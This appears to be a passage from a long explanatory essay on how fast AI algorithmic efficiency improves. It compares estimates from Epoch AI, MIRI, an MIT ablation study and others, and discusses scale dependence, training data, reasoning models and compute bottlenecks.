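Such lines often depend on only a few models. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar method as a check and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. As an extreme example of what can go wrong, they compare GPT-5 with Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold saving to every month gives 5¹², or about 240-million-fold, in a year.

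MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how little compute a developer needs to reproduce something a larger model has already done. Advancing the frontier means doing something no model could do before. The rates of progress on the two can differ greatly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the language model BERT's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

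Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a distilled copy almost matches it with 3 × 10²³. The catch-up saving is about 33-fold, but only because the calculation leaves out the 10²⁵ FLOP spent on the original. A developer with another 10²⁵ FLOP still couldn't use distillation to train a better model than the original, since no better model exists to learn from. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify.

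Benchmarks can also exaggerate catch-up. In the comments on the full version of MIRI's post, one reader argued that developers increasingly train for the tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that more of the later models are trained to reason. Reasoning models do more computation when they answer, so some of the computation saved in training may have moved to that stage. The same reader still thought it reasonable to estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in the discussion that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

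Catch-up is the relevant rate for estimating how soon a dangerous capability could be reached with much less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that a regulatory threshold based on training compute would have to keep falling. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the lower rate and about 3 × 10²¹ at the higher one.

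### Separating algorithms from cheaper hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, started from prices instead of training compute, which many companies keep secret. They calculated what it cost to run a model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

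ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

so that β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed level of performance. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell five- to tenfold a year.

Three things can lower that price: better algorithms, cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the fall in hardware prices. For example, if the price fell by a factor of four and hardware prices fell by a factor of 1.35, a factor of about three would remain. Their actual estimate for algorithms is also about threefold a year.

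The rate varied with performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest score range but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. The open-weight sample was too small to cover the coding benchmark, so the threefold figure relies on two tests and less than two years of data.

It also measures the cost of running a model, not of training it. Developers can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run, but this can increase training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The paper describes the threefold figure as a less than ideal measure, but includes it in a combined estimate because it is close to the rate for training.

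The cost of achieving a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result beside the eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold gain a year. The three correspond to halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure concerns inference prices, the second concerns text prediction up to 2023, and the third is a guess.

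### Which rate to use

The table converts the main estimates to the same unit.

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | training to a fixed loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | training to a fixed capability | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
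| MIRI | catching up with a capability | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a model at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 3× | – |

The later estimates for training are higher, but this doesn't prove that progress has sped up, because they use benchmarks instead of text prediction and include some of the gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. In his overview for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that software, meaning algorithms and data together, now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that the number might change from day to day.

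He also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain tenfold yearly progress. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs are not that different.

Official reports still tend to rely on older work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study. Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is used. Suleyman's eight-month halving time led to a projected gain in effective compute of nearly 1,400-fold by the end of 2028. The central *Rosetta Stone* rate would raise that to about 11,000-fold, and Whitfill's ninefold correction would reduce it to about 110-fold.

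## Do algorithmic gains depend on compute?

Each of these projections multiplies the growth in compute by the gain from better algorithms, as if the two were independent. They may not be, because a new algorithm may save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one, and because researchers need compute to find new algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), deals with the first reason. The MIT team tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023.

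### Undoing one invention at a time

The team ran an ablation test on a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each layer | normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
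| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalisation formula | the original formula | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | older schedules | under 1.05× |

These savings do not multiply. The team also built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once: the function inside each layer, the normalisation, the position encoding and the schedule. Based on the separate tests, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team compares this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

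The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the same loss as an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains had given an estimate of 21.7 times. The team then multiplied the 7.9 by rough figures from other papers for three things it had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

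### LSTMs and Transformers

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process a text one token at a time. After each token, they update a fixed-length list of numbers that serves as their memory, so they have to keep compressing the earlier text. A Transformer's attention instead lets each token draw directly on every earlier token. Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which raises hardware utilisation, but a comparison in FLOP does not count that advantage.

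To see whether the gap between the two designs changes with scale, the MIT team trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on compute. To halve the part of the loss above the floor of 1.9, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much compute, while a Transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the loss falls. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The team estimates that the ratio is about 77 for the compute that developers typically used in 2017.

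The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The component changes since 2017 therefore seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale tested. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also barely changed the exponent.

### Model size and data

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Under the 6ND rule, the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any added compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and trains it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and training text should grow about equally, and they named the model they trained this way Chinchilla. According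 to later studies, Kaplan and colleagues went wrong because they tested small models, left some parameters out of their counts, and used the same warm-up period for every training run.

The table applies the two rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, using the constants given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
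| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

At that budget, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss. The saving depends heavily on the budget. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules give nearly equal results, but at the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a saving of about 80-fold.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule. The MIT team acknowledges that nobody knows which rule many of them used. With GPT-3's compute, for example, Kaplan's rule would have called for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives an 11-fold saving over a model built to the rule but only a threefold saving over the real GPT-3.

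### The 3,360-fold total

For 2023, the MIT team extended its curves to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and combined the results:

| Change | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **11.7** | **100%** |

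The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the doublings. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The team suggests that the difference could come from better data and tokenisation, many small inventions, or errors in its exponents.

By this account, a developer with little compute gained far less. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole decade was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. If gains were equal at every scale, as is usually assumed, that developer would have gained the full 22,000-fold.

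The team's compute budget for 2023 is surprisingly small because it comes from the trend for all notable models, not just the largest. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much compute three years earlier. Based on the fitted curves, the combined gain from the first two changes would be about 1,300-fold at the team's budget but nearly 20,000-fold at the budget of Llama 3.1 405B.

The gain also depends on which model's budget is fixed. The 1,300-fold figure is how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the LSTM is given that budget instead, the same curves imply that a Transformer could match it with roughly 230 times less compute. This almost sixfold difference comes from the ambiguity, noted earlier, in the definition of a compute-equivalent gain.

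### Sixty-three per cent a year, or none

Scale dependence is another problem for any yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical developer who trains a new model every year with more compute than the last. Every model is a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, so the developer invents nothing after the first one.

Compared with an ordinary, "dense" Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, each model is twice as efficient. That factor never changes, so the measured rate of progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows with compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the gain rises with about the 0.35th power of compute, which is close to what the fitted exponents imply, then

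4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.63

and the measured rate is 63 per cent a year. Suppose the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM:

| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 4,330 times as much compute to match the year 3 model, but the whole increase came from a single old invention that becomes more valuable in larger models. Someone who saw only the middle column might wrongly conclude that researchers had been making steady discoveries and would continue to do so even if compute stopped growing. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from Gundlach's research group, suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may largely be an effect of scaling compute.

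The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save the same share of compute at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, cites two studies in its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that found the saving grows with compute. They disagree about its size, with one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the imaginary developer would show some progress against dense Transformers too. Scale-dependent changes would then be even more important, because the MIT team counted mixture-of-experts as scale-independent.

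Forethought also used figures from the study's first version, which ran to 2025, to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if compute had never grown. It found that efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of compute, doubling every 7 months, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, so progress at constant compute would have been very slow after that.

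### How far the curves reach

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. By the 6ND rule, the biggest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. To reach the 2023 budget, the MIT team had to extend the Transformer curve about 100,000-fold. The LSTM curve has to extend to more than 100 million times the largest test, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with the 2023 budget. When Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B, it extended its curve less than 4,000-fold.

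Small errors in the exponents therefore become large errors in the total. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger and kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The estimate has also changed between versions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930-fold in the abstract listed for the 2026 ICML conference, about twice the latest figure. The share from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90 per cent.

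The LSTM exponent is less well supported than the Transformer exponent, which agrees with another study that used the same tokeniser and similar data. The team found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. Finding the best way to scale Transformers took the field years, and a similar effort might have improved LSTMs. The team did test a second LSTM layer, which made the model worse. The experiments used texts only 128 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about longer texts, where the Transformer's direct access to earlier tokens might help more.

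Other evidence is mixed on whether a new design can change the exponent. Several studies found that design hardly affects it, while one on speech recognition found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. The direction of the MIT result seems fairly reliable for this one transition, since the gap grew nearly fourfold between two modest loss levels, but the size of the gap at 10²² FLOP is much less certain.

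The study also left much of what developers improved untested, including data, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers), and anything developed after 2023. On data, it cites a large comparison that found most historical web datasets within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of the newest one claimed a tenfold gain. Some of the untested improvements may also depend on scale. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to work better on larger models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it, but found no conclusive evidence. Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped when compute was scarce but became counterproductive with enough compute.

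*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view of the core algorithm, crediting the Transformer and "maybe" another tenfold improvement since 2018. It relies mainly on the MIT study, so it is not independent support.

### Did scaling decide what researchers found?

If most past gains needed growing compute, one might expect algorithmic progress to slow down sharply when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) gives a reason to doubt this in an appendix. It begins with two simple formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

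capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under the first formula, doubling A doubles capability whatever T is. Under the second, better algorithms help only until A equals T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing until the developer has more compute. The paper says that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That seems too strong, given how far the team had to extrapolate.

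The appendix then gives another explanation for the same result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to get larger. A laboratory that will have four times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only at today's scale. It also couldn't test a method that needs a thousand times the compute it has. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors favor methods that use whatever resource is becoming cheaper. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for ways to improve small runs, as many academic groups already do.

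The MIT experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because they cover only the methods researchers found, not others they could have found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that small models had more room for improvement than the ablations found. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of the gain came from replacing LSTMs. But better use of the chips also shortens training, and some of the gain may come from better data. Even so, the 700-fold reduction is hard to reconcile with the 1.33-fold gain from the Retro to the modern Transformer unless most of the improvement came from things the MIT team did not test.

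Forethought thinks scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of algorithmic progress. Past progress at constant compute looks slower than people had believed, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But if different methods become useful at each level of compute, those at future levels may be more or less valuable than the ones researchers have found so far, so the historical rate is a poor guide.

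### What past innovations took to find

Methods that help mainly at large scale are also harder to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Anyone who compared the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen almost no difference. The Transformer's advantage was easier to recognise because, by the MIT team's estimate, it was already large at the compute levels of 2017.

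Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute such discoveries took. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wanted to know whether a government could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to chips. He listed 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The table shows some of his examples.

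| Innovation | What it does | Experiments, FLOP | Chips, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits words into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | relates tokens through attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | normalises numbers more simply | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
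| FlashAttention (2022) | computes attention with less data movement | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The experiments in the Transformer paper would take a single H100 little more than a day at the speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1. They used about a millionth of that model's training compute.

ZeRO's inventors needed many chips to test it, but they didn't have to train a whole model to see whether it harmed quality, because it changes how chips share the work without changing the result of the calculation. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations for similar reasons.

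Among the others, the compute used for experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. It grew faster than chips' performance per dollar, so researchers were also spending more, but slower than the compute used in the largest training runs. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. About half would have been possible if each experiment had been capped at the training compute of GPT-2, or if hardware had been capped at the equivalent of eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap might develop more than half, since they could run smaller experiments, stop failures earlier or let their chips run for longer.

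But Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, because published papers seldom report failed experiments. The figures also leave out the follow-up work that showed whether an idea still helped in large models, everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and all work on post-training. And half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress, since the MIT study credits most of the gain to one or two of them. The Transformer, the most important, was among those that took the least compute to discover, but nobody knows whether the next major innovation will take as little.

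### Experiments or researchers

Companies use far more computing power for experiments than one would expect from Barnett's totals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that never became part of a product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar. This shows that companies value experiments, but not how much algorithmic progress would slow if they ran fewer.

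The answer depends on how easily researchers' effort can replace compute. More or better researchers might design experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer of them. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, which is also possible, adding researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. When researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company with a σ of 1 uses about 10 per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer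 one limits progress. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions.

The result depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu used raw computing power, σ was 2.6, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.1. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and researchers perfect complements.

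Both results come from the same trend. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it could replace researchers. But the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes five times as big, one experiment at full scale costs 2.5 times as much. Measured by the cost of full-scale experiments, compute was becoming more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

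Neither number deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and many of the salaries were estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is about nine times the compute of the final runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but they warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the second result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which by itself pushes σ towards zero.

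Adding the size of the largest training runs to the first equation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. That is one point in favour of the second result, but Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also names experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves it to future research.

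More data of the same kind may not show whether algorithmic gains depend on compute, because staff and compute have grown quickly together. Staff numbers at leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more chips. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

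Labs can now also use compute to do some of the researchers' work, by running AI models that propose and test improvements. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. How far this can replace people is unclear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a test by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including the chips for its experiments. Human contributors made less progress per dollar at first, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much less.

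## Data, reasoning and compute at the time of use

The studies of algorithmic progress so far mostly compared model designs. Developers have also improved the text they train models on and, since late 2024, have taught models to work through a problem before answering. Both changes are separate from faster chips and better architectures, and both can use compute that a model's training total doesn't include.

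### Better training text

Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren made the same argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that tests the idea for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

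The experiment combined seven model recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, the rule for adjusting the weights, and settings such as the size of the training steps. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest pair was the recipe of the open model OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. Such filtering can involve training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

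The team trained the models from scratch with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They looked for the least compute with which the newer text or recipe matched the score that the 2019 version reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold (3.6 doublings), to about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while newer recipes cut it only 3.7-fold (1.9 doublings).

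Multiplying the two savings would give 44-fold, but the newest recipe and collection together improved on the oldest pair by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Dwarkesh Podcast calls the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. That test concerns scores rather than compute, and it used a single training run for each combination.

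The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of the Pile helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding test might well have reversed the order. One reader objected that the team should have used generative perplexity, which measures how well a second model can predict the text that the first one writes. That would avoid multiple-choice questions, but the result would depend on the choice of second model.

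A 12-fold saving is large compared with the factor of three that the MIT study of algorithmic progress cited for most older web datasets. *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 comparison of training sets, produced a new dataset that also exceeded that factor. A model trained on it performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 language tasks with 6.6 times less compute. Some of this saving is unrelated to data quality, because Meta trained its small models for longer than would minimise training compute, to make them better for their size.

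I think the figures conflict less than they seem to. Most of the older datasets may have been similar in quality, and the large gains may have come only when developers began to filter data with classifiers. The MIT team also measured loss, whereas the newer experiment measured test scores, and a filter designed to raise test scores should look better on tests than on loss. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the MIT study, has stressed that the team does not claim data must account for the gains the study left unexplained.

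None of this shows how much higher-quality text helps the largest models. An H100 at the speed Meta achieved could do 10¹⁹ operations in about seven hours, and Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four million times as many to train. Filtering may matter less at that scale, for two reasons given on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A large model can absorb good and bad text together, while a small one has little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

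Improvements to the model probably matter more at that scale than the 3.7-fold figure suggests. Many of them stop a long training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small run rarely has these problems, so the experiment could hardly detect this benefit.

The gains from better filtering are limited because most of the collections are drawn from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The experiment did not cover newly written expert material or synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that automated researchers could test many data improvements by training models on different text and comparing the results. Progress on data might therefore speed up if AI took over this work, but each test would require chips for another training run.

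### Learning to write out the working

Many of AI's gains over the past two years came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models reason at length.

Reasoning at length helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it has very few steps to work it out. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it then only has to add those results. Engineers call this written working a chain of thought.

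The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes reasoning training as an extra phase after pretraining. The model may begin by imitating worked solutions. It then attempts many problems, several times each, and a program checks the answers. The training software adjusts the weights so that token sequences that led to correct answers become more likely. Nobody has to specify the individual steps. If checking a result or trying a second approach leads to more correct answers, the model does it more often, and its reasoning tends to get longer.

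This works only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself. If it makes 16 attempts at each problem and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, fewer than 2 per cent of the problems will produce at least one correct answer, compared with about 81 per cent if one attempt in ten succeeds. Beren considers the breakthrough in reinforcement learning substantially a data breakthrough too, because models had become good enough before this stage to earn some reward.

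### A tenfold gain with a running cost

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's performance. It used a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's earlier models to find how much compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to reach o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute to get the gain.

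On GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude models mostly fell between 1-fold and 100-fold, centred around 10-fold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built from.

The gain comes partly from training and partly from longer answers. Epoch AI separated the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking", and found that they contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The developer pays for the training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

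These estimates are rough. Epoch AI guessed which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The curve may also overstate the benefit of pretraining compute, because OpenAI's later models had better algorithms as well as more compute. In that case, matching o1 would have taken even more compute than estimated from the curve, and the true gain from reasoning would be larger.

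The gain also varies by task. With a large thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mathematics competition test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph, for example. Reasoning seems to help most when a program can easily check the answer. Such tasks are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, so a tenfold gain on benchmarks may exaggerate the practical benefit.

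### What a training total leaves out

Longer answers can quickly make inference use more compute in total than training. Consider a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it writes a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each, at two operations per parameter per token, inference uses 10²³ FLOP a day and matches the training compute after 300 days. If reasoning makes the answers 15 times as long, inference matches it after 20 days.

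Even adding the operations together understates the hardware involved, because chips usually achieve a much lower share of their peak speed when they generate text. This also affects reinforcement learning, since the model generates text for all its attempts during training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining, but no more than 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. An operation in reinforcement learning therefore tends to take more chip time than one in pretraining.

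Synthetic data makes even a model's total training compute ambiguous. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model with 500 billion parameters, which then generates a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. Generating the text takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 3 × 10²⁵. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if one counts only its own training, 3.1 × 10²⁵ if one adds generating the text, and 1.31 × 10²⁶ if one also adds training the large model. The last total is more than four times the first, but attributing all of it to the smaller model would be wrong if the large model also had other uses.

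### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, suggests that total training compute is an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. Each earlier GPT generation had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) judged that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although it was better at many tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

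Epoch AI attributes the result to the new reasoning methods. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If better post-training allows the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, the total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million. These amounts are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's accounts.

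OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had, especially while Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Using a smaller model let OpenAI scale up post-training sooner.

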